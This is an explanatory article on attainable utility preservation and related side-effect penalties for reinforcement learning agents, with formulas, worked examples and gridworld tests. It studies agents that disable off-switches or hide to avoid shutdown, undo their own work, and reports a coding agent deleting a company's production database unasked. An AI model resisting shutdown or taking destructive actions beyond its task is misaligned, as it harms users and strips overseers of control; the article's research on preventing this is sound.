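# Do auxiliary objectives make AI agents cautious? Penalties on changed abilities, random goals and long-run regret

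## Flawed rewards, side effects and the idea of a second objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn it reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a number, and designers often get it wrong. An agent that is good at maximizing a wrong reward can do irreversible damage. One proposed safeguard gives the agent auxiliary objectives, which are additional reward functions, possibly random, that it does not pursue. The agent still pursues the designer's reward but is penalized for any action that changes how well it could pursue the others. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay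 able to pursue the one its designer should have specified.

### A robot that makes widgets

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R assigns a number to taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later reward count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps later is worth γᵗ now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

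Suppose a factory robot, a simplified variant of the robotic factory assistant in *Conservative Agency*, stands at a door across the room from a press. At the press it can make one widget per step, and each widget earns a reward of 1. Nothing else affects its reward. A painting machine, which can coat widgets as they come off the press, stands between the door and the press. The robot can reach the press in one step by shoving this machine over, which breaks it permanently, or in two steps by walking round it. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

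A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value of a state, V(s), is the most expected discounted reward that any policy could collect from there; AUP's name for the same quantity is attainable utility. Once the robot is at the press, a widget every step gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

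Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The symbol s′ stands for the next state, and E for the average over the next states that T allows. Shoving the machine earns no immediate reward and puts the robot at the press one step later, so the shove's Q-value at the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Walking round takes one more step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. AUP also needs a no-op, an action that does nothing. The no-op's Q-value at the door happens to be 8.1 too, because the robot wastes a step and then takes its best option, the shove.

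So the optimal policy breaks the machine for a gain of 0.9, which is less than the value of one widget made immediately. More training would not help, because the policy is already optimal for the reward as written. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) limits its definition of side effects to those that would remain even if an oracle supplied such a policy. Accidents during learning, such as a robot trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, are a separate problem with its own literature. Methods that prevent those accidents can still produce an agent that, once trained, maximizes a badly specified reward.

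All these values are for one reward function. If the robot instead earned 1 for each painted widget, the states, actions and transitions would stay the same, but V and Q would change. At the door, the robot could then collect 8.1 by walking round, but nothing after a shove. Auxiliary objectives rely on an agent being able to calculate such values for rewards it isn't trying to earn.

### Why nobody can list every side effect

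A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that must carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a negative reward for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and the next room holds other things. A reward function that covers only one aspect of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so the optimal policy will sacrifice any of it for the slightest gain on the task.

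Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The task part covers what the agent is for, and the environment part covers how it should behave whatever its task. Designers specify the task part tolerably well because they built the agent for that task. The environment part is harder because it has to cover everything else that could happen. The paper connects this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A formal account of an action has to settle what stays the same as well as what changes, and the list of things that stay the same has no natural end. In practice, designers write a reward, watch the agent, patch the reward and try again, but patches for the situations they have seen don't guarantee good behavior in new ones.

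People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to hurt than to help. Most work on side effects therefore relies on penalizing change in general as a rough substitute for the environment part of the reward. The substitute is rough because some side effects are welcome, and Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

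Unrequested damage of this sort is a current problem for deployed agents. In April 2026, an AI coding agent doing a routine job for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's entire production database without being asked, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The database held reservations and other live data that PocketOS's clients rely on. The hosting company later restored the data from separate backups.

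### Reward design as a repeated game

Flawed rewards would be only a nuisance if designers could always correct them. Turner and colleagues treat the process of correction as a game with many rounds. The designer writes a reward function, called the primary reward, and the agent computes and follows a policy that is optimal for it. After seeing what happens, the designer corrects the reward, the agent optimizes the corrected version, and so on. The true reward would express everything the designer wants, but the agent has no access to it. The agent's regret is the gap between the true reward it collects and the most it could have collected. The designer should care about regret over the whole game, so a bad first round matters much less if the later rounds can still go well.

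Suppose the widget robot's designer wanted painted widgets but forgot to write "painted". With the true reward from the start, the robot would have walked round the machine and then made painted widgets forever, for a total of 8.1. Suppose instead that it follows the primary reward, and the designer notices the mistake after two plain widgets. If the robot walked round the machine, it loses only the reward for those two widgets, so the regret is 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.5. If it shoved the machine over, it can no longer make painted widgets, so the regret is the full 8.1, even if the designer corrects the reward one step after the shove.

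The argument for AUP is that damage like this seldom affects only one goal. Spilled paint hinders every objective that involves a clean floor, and broken equipment hinders every objective that needs its products. If an action makes many reward functions harder to achieve, the true one is probably among them, so an agent that avoids such actions protects the true reward without any information about it. Other approaches require more from the designer. Constrained methods need a list of the constraints that matter, and robust methods need a set of candidate rewards that the designer can vouch for, whereas Turner and colleagues do not assume that the true reward is among the auxiliary ones.

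That "probably" is justified only if the ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. Turner and colleagues give an everyday example (someone out hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly), then treat it as an empirical question. The inference looks weakest for things that people treasure but few other goals depend on, such as a photograph on the foreman's desk. The game also assumes that the designer will notice the error and still be able to fix it.

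### What "cautious" can mean

Turner and colleagues aim for conservative agency, by which they mean optimizing the primary reward while preserving the ability to optimize others. "Cautious" is the natural everyday word for this, but people use it for several properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

One sense of caution is having few side effects on the state of the world. A robot that is cautious in this sense makes its widgets but otherwise leaves the factory much as it would have been without the robot.

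Preserving options is different, because it concerns what the agent could still do. A robot that stacks every crate in a warehouse against the far wall has caused a large side effect, but it has lost very little ability if it can carry the crates back. The two aims can conflict. Amodei and colleagues point out that a crude penalty on an agent's influence over its surroundings could give it a reason to smash a vase, because it would then no longer be able to break the vase later.

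AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people switch it off or replace its reward. An agent with few side effects is not necessarily corrigible. A robot could leave every object on the factory floor untouched and still evade the person coming to turn it off. A goal of preserving options can give the robot more reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve almost nothing once it is off. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot that hides in the factory to avoid deactivation, and they give this case as their reason for making AUP penalize gains in ability as well as losses. They add that the agent should accept shutdown but have no incentive to shut itself down.

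Low regret over the repeated game depends on the agent preserving its options and accepting correction. The robot can't act on a corrected reward if the painting machine is gone, and nobody can install the correction if the robot is hiding. Side effects matter for regret only to the extent that the true reward penalizes them, though in a real factory it would penalize many.

### From low impact to attainable utility

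The idea of penalizing an agent for the size of its effects is a little older than AUP. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, whose text is dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed giving a powerful AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for impact (not a reward), and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the AI could easily come close to, and the penalty to have no limit, so that no success at filtering spam could outweigh an enormous impact.

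An AI's impact has to be measured against a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never turned on. They gave that world a small probability by imagining that the start signal had to cross an unstable gas that would very occasionally block it. Deciding what to compare between the two worlds was harder. Every action moves particles, and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify the difference, so every action has a huge impact if the worlds are compared in enough detail. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalizing the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values. They also proposed taking a large set of different utility functions and checking that knowing whether the AI had turned on made little expected difference to any of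 them.

That second answer is a recognizable precursor of auxiliary objectives, but it measures expected utility rather than the utility the robot could attain. Suppose a utility function counts painted widgets and nobody plans to paint any. The expected number is zero whether or not the robot breaks the painting machine, so a check on that expectation detects no impact, even though breaking the machine changes how many painted widgets the robot could make if it tried. Armstrong and Levinstein let their check take further facts as given, and a coming order for painted widgets, for example, would reveal the loss. Measuring attainable utility reveals it without any such fact.

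In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects as one of five practical research problems and considered several possible penalties. The simplest is based on the distance between the present state and the starting state, but an agent under that penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, but the result still depends on how one represents states and distances. A spinning fan, for example, may count as constant or as constantly changing. They also considered penalizing the agent's potential for influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water there. They found empowerment a poor measure of this potential because it tracks how precisely an agent's actions control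 its future states, not how large the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

In their review of the field in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an argument that shows the problem with measuring physical change. An AI's actions nudge the Earth very slightly, and over a billion years this alters the orbits of the planets. Measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. A usable measure therefore needs some idea of which changes matter, which is close to what the designer failed to write down in the first place.

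In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting the loss of access to states, a measure called relative reachability. AUP followed a year later and replaced states with reward functions. It counts a change to the extent that the change alters what the agent could achieve, so a planet displaced a billion years from now hardly counts. If the auxiliary objectives of the robot at the door include painted widgets, the shove that gains it 0.9 also wipes out an attainable utility of 8.1, and AUP subtracts a penalty for that loss from the robot's reward.

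## How the penalty on changed abilities is computed

AUP measures the loss of the painting machine by comparing each action with the no-op, which is doing nothing for one step. If the robot at the door does nothing for one step and then makes painted widgets as well as it can, it collects 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If it shoves the machine over, it collects nothing, so the shove changes this ability by 7.29. Walking round is worth 8.1, which is 0.81 more than the no-op, and AUP counts that change too, although it is a gain. The full method repeats this comparison for every auxiliary objective and combines the results into one number.

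### From auxiliary rewards to the AUP reward

The designer first supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to R_N. They can be very crude. For their gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), Turner and colleagues generated 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 online essay that introduced AUP, had used every computable utility function, more than any real agent could evaluate.

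The agent then learns a Q-function for each auxiliary reward, which gives it N numbers for every action it could take. The penalty adds up how far each of them lies from the corresponding number for the no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, the action of doing nothing, which always has a penalty of zero. Because the penalty uses absolute values, a gain on one objective cannot cancel a loss on another. For example, an action that adds 5 to one attainable utility and subtracts 5 from another has a penalty of 10.

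The size of this sum is arbitrary, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles it without changing anything the agent can do. AUP therefore divides it by a scale term, usually the no-op's total:

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)

This choice requires positive auxiliary rewards, because otherwise the total could be zero or negative. Dividing the penalty by the scale gives the change in attainable utility as a fraction of the total the agent could attain after waiting a step. An action that puts every auxiliary objective out of reach has a ratio of 1, the maximum for losses. The ratio has no upper limit for gains. For example, an action that made every attainable utility ten times as large would have a ratio of 9.

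Finally, AUP multiplies the ratio by the penalty weight λ, a number of zero or more that the designer chooses, and subtracts the result from the primary reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent maximizes the discounted sum of R_AUP rather than of R. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor stay the same.

### A vase in the way

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary objectives and can reach its goal by smashing through a vase or by walking around it. Smashing the vase earns a primary reward of 1, the slightly slower walk earns 0.95, and doing nothing earns 0.

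| | No-op | Smash through | Walk round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, objective 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Q-value, objective 2 | 6 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Q-value, objective 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Penalty ÷ scale of 20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Primary reward | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| AUP reward | 0 | 1 − 0.30λ | 0.95 − 0.04λ |

The agent walks round the vase when 0.95 − 0.04λ is greater than 1 − 0.30λ, which is when λ exceeds 0.05/0.26, or about 0.19. At λ = 0.1 it smashes the vase, because smashing earns an AUP reward of 0.97 and walking round earns 0.946. At λ = 0.67, the default in the gridworld experiments, it walks round, because walking round earns 0.92 and smashing earns 0.80. The agent would do nothing only if λ rose above about 24.

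The calculation has no term for vases. Smashing the vase gets a large penalty because objective 2 happens to depend heavily on something the smash destroys. If all three objectives had been like objective 1, smashing would have had no penalty and walking round would have had a small one.

The example covers a single step. Over many steps, the agent's choice can change because it is penalized only once for breaking the vase but may keep benefiting. Once the vase is broken, the no-op leaves it broken too, so later actions carry no penalty for the breakage. Suppose smashing the vase also opened a shortcut that gave an extra reward of 0.1 at every later step, with no further penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut would add 0.9 in total, and the agent at λ = 0.67 would again choose to smash the vase.

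In one set of experiments in Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the episode continued after the agent reached its goal, so the agent could collect primary reward for many steps while incurring the same penalty as before. Turner multiplied the primary reward by 1 − γ to compensate. With γ at 0.996, this reduced each unit of reward to 0.004.

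### Learning the Q-values

In a small world the agent can store each Q-function as a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, it updates each table as follows:

Target = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · (the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

New Qᵢ(s, a) = old Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (Target − old Qᵢ(s, a))

This is ordinary Q-learning, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between an entry and its target that one update closes. If an entry is 4, the auxiliary reward for the step is 0.5, the best entry in the next state is 5, and γ is 0.9, then the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. With α at 0.5, the update moves the entry to 4.5.

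The agent keeps one more table, for R_AUP itself, and updates it by the same rule. It can use each step of experience to update all the tables, because the transition from s to s′ does not depend on the reward function. With 30 auxiliary objectives, that means 31 updates per step. In the gridworlds, the agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes. For another 2,000, it usually chose the best action in its AUP table and otherwise explored at random.

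The discount factor affects the penalty as well as the value of later reward. For the robot at the door, one step towards the press raises the attainable utility for painted widgets from 7.29 to 8.1, an increase of 11%. If γ were 0.996, the same step would raise it by only 0.4%. A low discount factor therefore makes ordinary movement look like impact, an effect Turner and colleagues observed in their experiments. In a gridworld where the agent has to push a crate without wedging it in a corner, they got the best results with γ at about 0.996. When γ was closer to 1, the agent needed too much experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

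### The version for larger worlds

Tables are useless in a world with billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced them with neural networks and simplified the formula:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · (|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|)

This version averages the changes over the auxiliary set and has no scale term. In the vase example, the average change is 2 for smashing and 0.27 for walking round, so walking round scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.03, compared with 0.19 in the other version. The same value of λ therefore has a different effect in each version.

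The researchers also changed the order of training. In the standard setup, the agent spent a million steps learning the Q-function for a single auxiliary reward. They then froze that network and trained the agent on the AUP reward for another 3.9 million steps. As a result, the auxiliary Q-values no longer shifted while the agent learned its task, but any errors in them were never corrected.

The 2020 paper also proves an upper limit on the penalty for changes that the agent can easily undo. Suppose that the agent can get from state x to state y in k steps and back in another k, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. From x, the agent can always go to y, receiving no reward on the way in the worst case, and then do whatever is best from there. The attainable utility V(x) is therefore at least γᵏ · V(y), and the same argument works in the other direction. So the two attainable utilities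 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), whatever the reward function. With γ at 0.9, the maximum possible difference is 10, but the limit is 1 for states one step apart and about 6.5 for states ten steps apart. The penalty is therefore small when the agent moves a crate that it can easily move back, but the limit does not apply if it breaks something beyond repair.

### What the proofs establish

An agent that learns all its tables at once calculates R_AUP from auxiliary Q-values that are still wrong, so the reward for the same action changes during training. Even so, Turner and colleagues prove that the Q-values for R_AUP converge to their correct values with probability 1.

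The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a scale term that stays positive and converges. It also assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The proof has three steps.

1. Each auxiliary table converges, because it is ordinary Q-learning on a fixed reward. Once every entry is within ε/2N of its correct value, the penalty is within ε of its own, since it contains only 2N such entries.
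2. The penalty and the scale both converge, and the scale stays clear of zero, so their ratio converges. Therefore R_AUP converges too.
3. An error of δ in the reward at every step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ) in a Q-value. As the error in R_AUP shrinks, the Q-values that the agent is learning approach the correct ones.

The gridworld experiments did not quite meet these conditions, because the learning rate stayed at 1 throughout. That should do little harm where the same action always has the same result. The theorem does not cover the neural networks used in the 2020 version.

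Turner and colleagues also prove how rescaling and shifting a reward function affects the penalty. Multiplying the function by a positive number c and adding a constant b does not change which policy is best. Each Q-value becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ), since the agent receives the extra b at every step forever. The b/(1 − γ) term cancels when AUP subtracts the no-op's Q-value from the action's, so the penalty is multiplied by c. The paper called this an invariance property. Turner later renamed it equivariance, which is more accurate because the penalty changes in proportion to c.

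The scale term determines whether the AUP reward stays the same. Dividing by the no-op's total removes the effect of c but not of b. If γ is 0.9 and the designer of the vase agent adds 1 to every auxiliary reward, every Q-value rises by 10. The penalty for smashing the vase is still 6, but the scale grows from 20 to 50, so the scaled penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.12. λ must now be about 0.48 before the agent walks around the vase, even though its auxiliary objectives are essentially the same.

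The designer can avoid this by using the penalty of some mild action as the scale term, because dividing by it cancels both b and c. The idea comes from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposed a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends a signal. The penalty for making that paperclip becomes the unit. If it is 0.4, smashing the vase has a scaled penalty of 15 paperclips and walking round has one of 2. The agent then has a reason to make paperclip production more disruptive, since a larger unit shrinks its other scaled penalties, so the essay adds a penalty for any action that the agent expects to enlarge the unit. If the unit falls to zero, the agent must do nothing.

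Similarly, if the designer multiplies the primary reward by c, multiplying λ by c as well leaves the best policy unchanged. Switching the reward from dollars to cents without changing λ makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward.

Neither result shows that the agent's policy is safe. Convergence means the agent learns the correct Q-values for R_AUP, but the best policy for R_AUP may still be destructive. The theorem holds for the vase agent at λ = 0.1, which smashes the vase, and even at λ = 0, where AUP is ordinary reward maximization. Designers can use the rescaling result only to identify which changes of unit matter. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers should not rely blindly on even a well-tested side effect penalty.

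### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote down a formula that covers AUP and several of its relatives:

Deviation = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(current state))

Here x runs over the things whose value the agent tracks, Vₓ is the value of a state according to x, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty. For AUP, x runs over the auxiliary reward functions and f is the absolute value. The weights are 1/N in the averaged version, and Naiff and Goel recover the 2019 version by setting each weight to 1 divided by the scale. For relative reachability, x runs over all states of the world, Vₓ is how easily the agent can reach state x, and f counts losses and ignores gains.

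The formula compares states, whereas AUP as Turner and colleagues define it compares Q-values. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an action has an even chance of raising or lowering an attainable utility by 5. Its Q-value averages the two outcomes, so the measured change is zero and AUP applies no penalty. Comparing the resulting state with the baseline gives a change of 5 either way. A penalty on Q-values can therefore be zero for a risky action, unless the action changes the Q-value for another auxiliary objective.

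The choice of f is independent of the rest. Counting only losses in the vase example leaves the penalty for smashing the vase at 6 and lowers the penalty for walking around it from 0.8 to 0.6. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only losses, averaging the negative changes across several Q-functions. Turner also tried dropping the absolute value, which penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses. In the vase example, that rule would reward the agent for smashing the vase. In Turner's small gridworlds it led to the same behavior as standard AUP, which suggests that those tests could not distinguish the two rules.

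Some recent variants keep the sum of differences but no longer measure attainable utility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts the penalty to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world and has only beliefs about it. The penalty is the average absolute change in the expected value of a set of auxiliary utilities, and Nayebi gives it enough weight to take priority over the task reward rather than trade off against it. Each utility applies to the state itself, not to what the agent could achieve from there. One of Nayebi's examples is whether the off-switch still works, so the penalty does register when people lose the ability to use it. A utility that counted painted widgets would miss the broken painting machine, as Armstrong and Levinstein's check on expected utility did.

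Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, allow any numerical score in place of a Q-value. In one of their experiments, ten copies of a small language model rate code changes proposed by a stronger model, and the penalty is the total absolute difference between their ratings of a proposal and of a cautious alternative. This avoids solving an auxiliary planning problem for every objective, which is infeasible for most language-model agents. It also changes the effect of the absolute value, since a proposal that every overseer rates as safer than the cautious alternative is penalized for being different.

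Overman and Bayati criticize the original AUP for giving no formal guarantee about how often an agent does harm, and they prove one for their own method. They drop the scale term and adjust λ after each observed outcome, which keeps long-run average harm at or below a target the user sets. The proof requires that the cautious alternative is always harmless, that every other action gets a penalty above zero, and that someone observes the harm after each action. They concede that a limit on the average is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

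## What an action is compared with, and five small tests

AUP compares an action with doing nothing for one step. A designer could instead compare the world with how it was when the agent started, or with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. Researchers call this reference point the baseline, and a badly chosen one gives the agent new reasons to do harm. The deviation measure, which turns the difference from the baseline into a number, can do the same. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two choices to trace a bad incentive to one or the other, and Turner and colleagues tested AUP by changing them one at a time.

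### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, as Amodei and colleagues noted, the agent resists changes that nature or people make, which researchers call interference.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, Sushi, to test for it. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty knocked the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it there.

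*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is set to zero and only the auxiliary term remains, some policy does better than the default course of action. This counts as an incentive to interfere because the agent would depart from the default for some purpose other than its task.

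The inaction baseline avoids this problem by comparing the present with a world where the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world where the AI was never turned on, while later researchers usually use one where the agent takes the no-op at every step. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen.

Most tasks are meant to make the world different from what it would have been without the agent. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the vase off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so the agent is penalized at every later step because the vase is whole. If that penalty is 0.1 per step and 18 steps remain, leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 1.8, which is more than the reward. The agent scores highest by collecting its reward and then putting the vase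 back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it.

Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's true goal. The starting state is the right comparison if the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline is right if processes already under way will arrange the world well when left alone. The stepwise baseline allows for processes that keep responding to the agent, most importantly people. If a worker moves some crates to make room for the robot, the new arrangement becomes part of what the robot should leave alone.

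### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues explain why they penalize gains in ability with the example of a robot that hides in the factory to avoid deactivation. If the robot does nothing, someone switches it off, and its attainable utility falls to zero for every auxiliary objective. If it hides, it keeps an attainable utility of, say, 10 for each. Hiding only increases attainable utility compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero, and the robot hides to keep earning its primary reward. A penalty that uses absolute values counts the change of 10 for each objective.

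Shutdown affects almost every objective, so even randomly chosen objectives can help detect an attempt to avoid it. They are much less useful for detecting other ways of resisting correction. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online essay on the method's results, acknowledges that AUP agents don't necessarily avoid manipulating people if doing so gains them no power.

Krakovna and colleagues tested an off-switch with the inaction baseline, using both relative reachability and attainable utility. As predicted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch under both measures, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The difference did not appear in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Whether penalizing any change protects the off-switch therefore depends partly on how the designer models shutdown.

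Counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements. If the widget robot repaired a broken painting machine, the attainable utility for painted widgets would rise by as much as it falls when the robot breaks the machine, so the penalty would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues list this as a drawback, since an absolute penalty can hinder desirable change more than a penalty on losses alone would.

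### Effects that arrive late

The shutdown argument rests on the assumption that doing nothing leads to the robot being switched off. AUP's basic formula includes only one step of doing nothing, which is often too short.

Turner and colleagues show this with a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. If it does so at the first step, it stays on forever and collects

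1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 250 when γ is 0.996. The comparison should be with shutdown, which is worth nothing. But the no-op's Q-value assumes optimal action from the second step on, and the optimal action is to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, when it should be 250. Even that may be generous. They count the waiting step as worth nothing, although the agent is still on during it. If that step also earns 1, the two values are equal and there is no penalty at all.

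The same thing happens whenever the agent could make a change one step later just as well as now. Suppose it puts a vase on a moving belt. It could still take the vase off, so its attainable utilities hardly change. If it then does nothing, the vase breaks, but the penalty is zero because the baseline at that point is also doing nothing.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates two cases. In one, the agent takes the proposed action and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The penalty compares the attainable utilities at the ends of the two simulations. In the off-switch example from *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the agent disables the switch and then waits four steps in the first simulation, and waits five steps in the second. It is still on at the end of the first and off at the end of the second, so the penalty reflects the full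 difference in attainable utility. The agent needs a model of the environment to run these simulations.

A comparison at one chosen step still misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over the whole simulated future:

Rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is the state just after the action, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. Suppose an auxiliary objective is worth 1 while the vase can still be saved and 0 once it has broken, and the belt will break it in two steps. With γ at 0.9, the rollout value after putting the vase on the belt is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The rollout value would be 1 if the agent had left the vase where it was, so the difference is 0.81. Comparing only the states immediately after each choice gives a difference of zero. If the breakage were 20 steps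 away, the rollout difference would be about 0.12.

### The door left open

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets that effect in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. That penalty is the same whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so the penalty for walking away is zero.

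A penalty that uses absolute values can discourage the agent from preventing damage it has set in motion. If the vase accounts for a change of 5, the agent gets a penalty of 5 for opening the door, and may get another 5 for closing it, because that saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Krakovna under her forum name, describes a more serious case. If a car's driver accelerates and then does nothing, the car rolls through a red light and hits a pedestrian. An agent with the stepwise baseline is penalized for the collision when it accelerates. After that it gets no penalty for driving on, and would probably be penalized for stopping.

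For an agent with an AUP-style penalty, each of the three baselines therefore goes wrong in a different place:

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase rescued from the belt | Door opened on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Closes the door |
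| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back are both offsetting, but keeping the vase safe was the purpose of the task, while the open door was only a by-product of getting to the store. None of the three baselines contains information about a task's purpose.

Vika's post proposes putting that information in the primary reward. The agent would use the inaction baseline, which gives it a reason to close the door. It would also earn reward in every state where the vase is safe, not just once for the rescue, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. This relies only on the task part of the reward, which is the easier part to write.

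Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of those finished states. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent receives reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would leave those consequences in place and be free to undo everything else. They describe how this might work for a task with a definite goal state, but leave open how it would work for other tasks.

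Other proposals change how far back the comparison goes. Vika's post suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, which works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Naiff and Goel consider a limited time window, within which the agent would have a reason to clean up after itself. They think short-term offsetting is mostly harmless or useful, but reversing a change made long ago could do severe damage because people will have made plans around it. The penalty would still miss effects that appear after the window closes.

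Turner, commenting on Vika's post, liked the idea of comparing each action with the present state but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now, so letting someone switch it off would count as an enormous change.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, taking four from earlier safety research and building the fifth, Correction, themselves. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

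| Gridworld | Situation | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A crate stands between the agent and the goal | Pushing the crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good |
| Damage | A person paces back and forth near the route to the goal | Bumping into the person, who then disappears |
| Correction | The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch | Disabling the off-switch |
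| Offset | A belt carries a vase towards a wall, where it will disappear | Rescuing the vase and then putting it back |
| Interference | A pallet is moving towards a person | Blocking the pallet |

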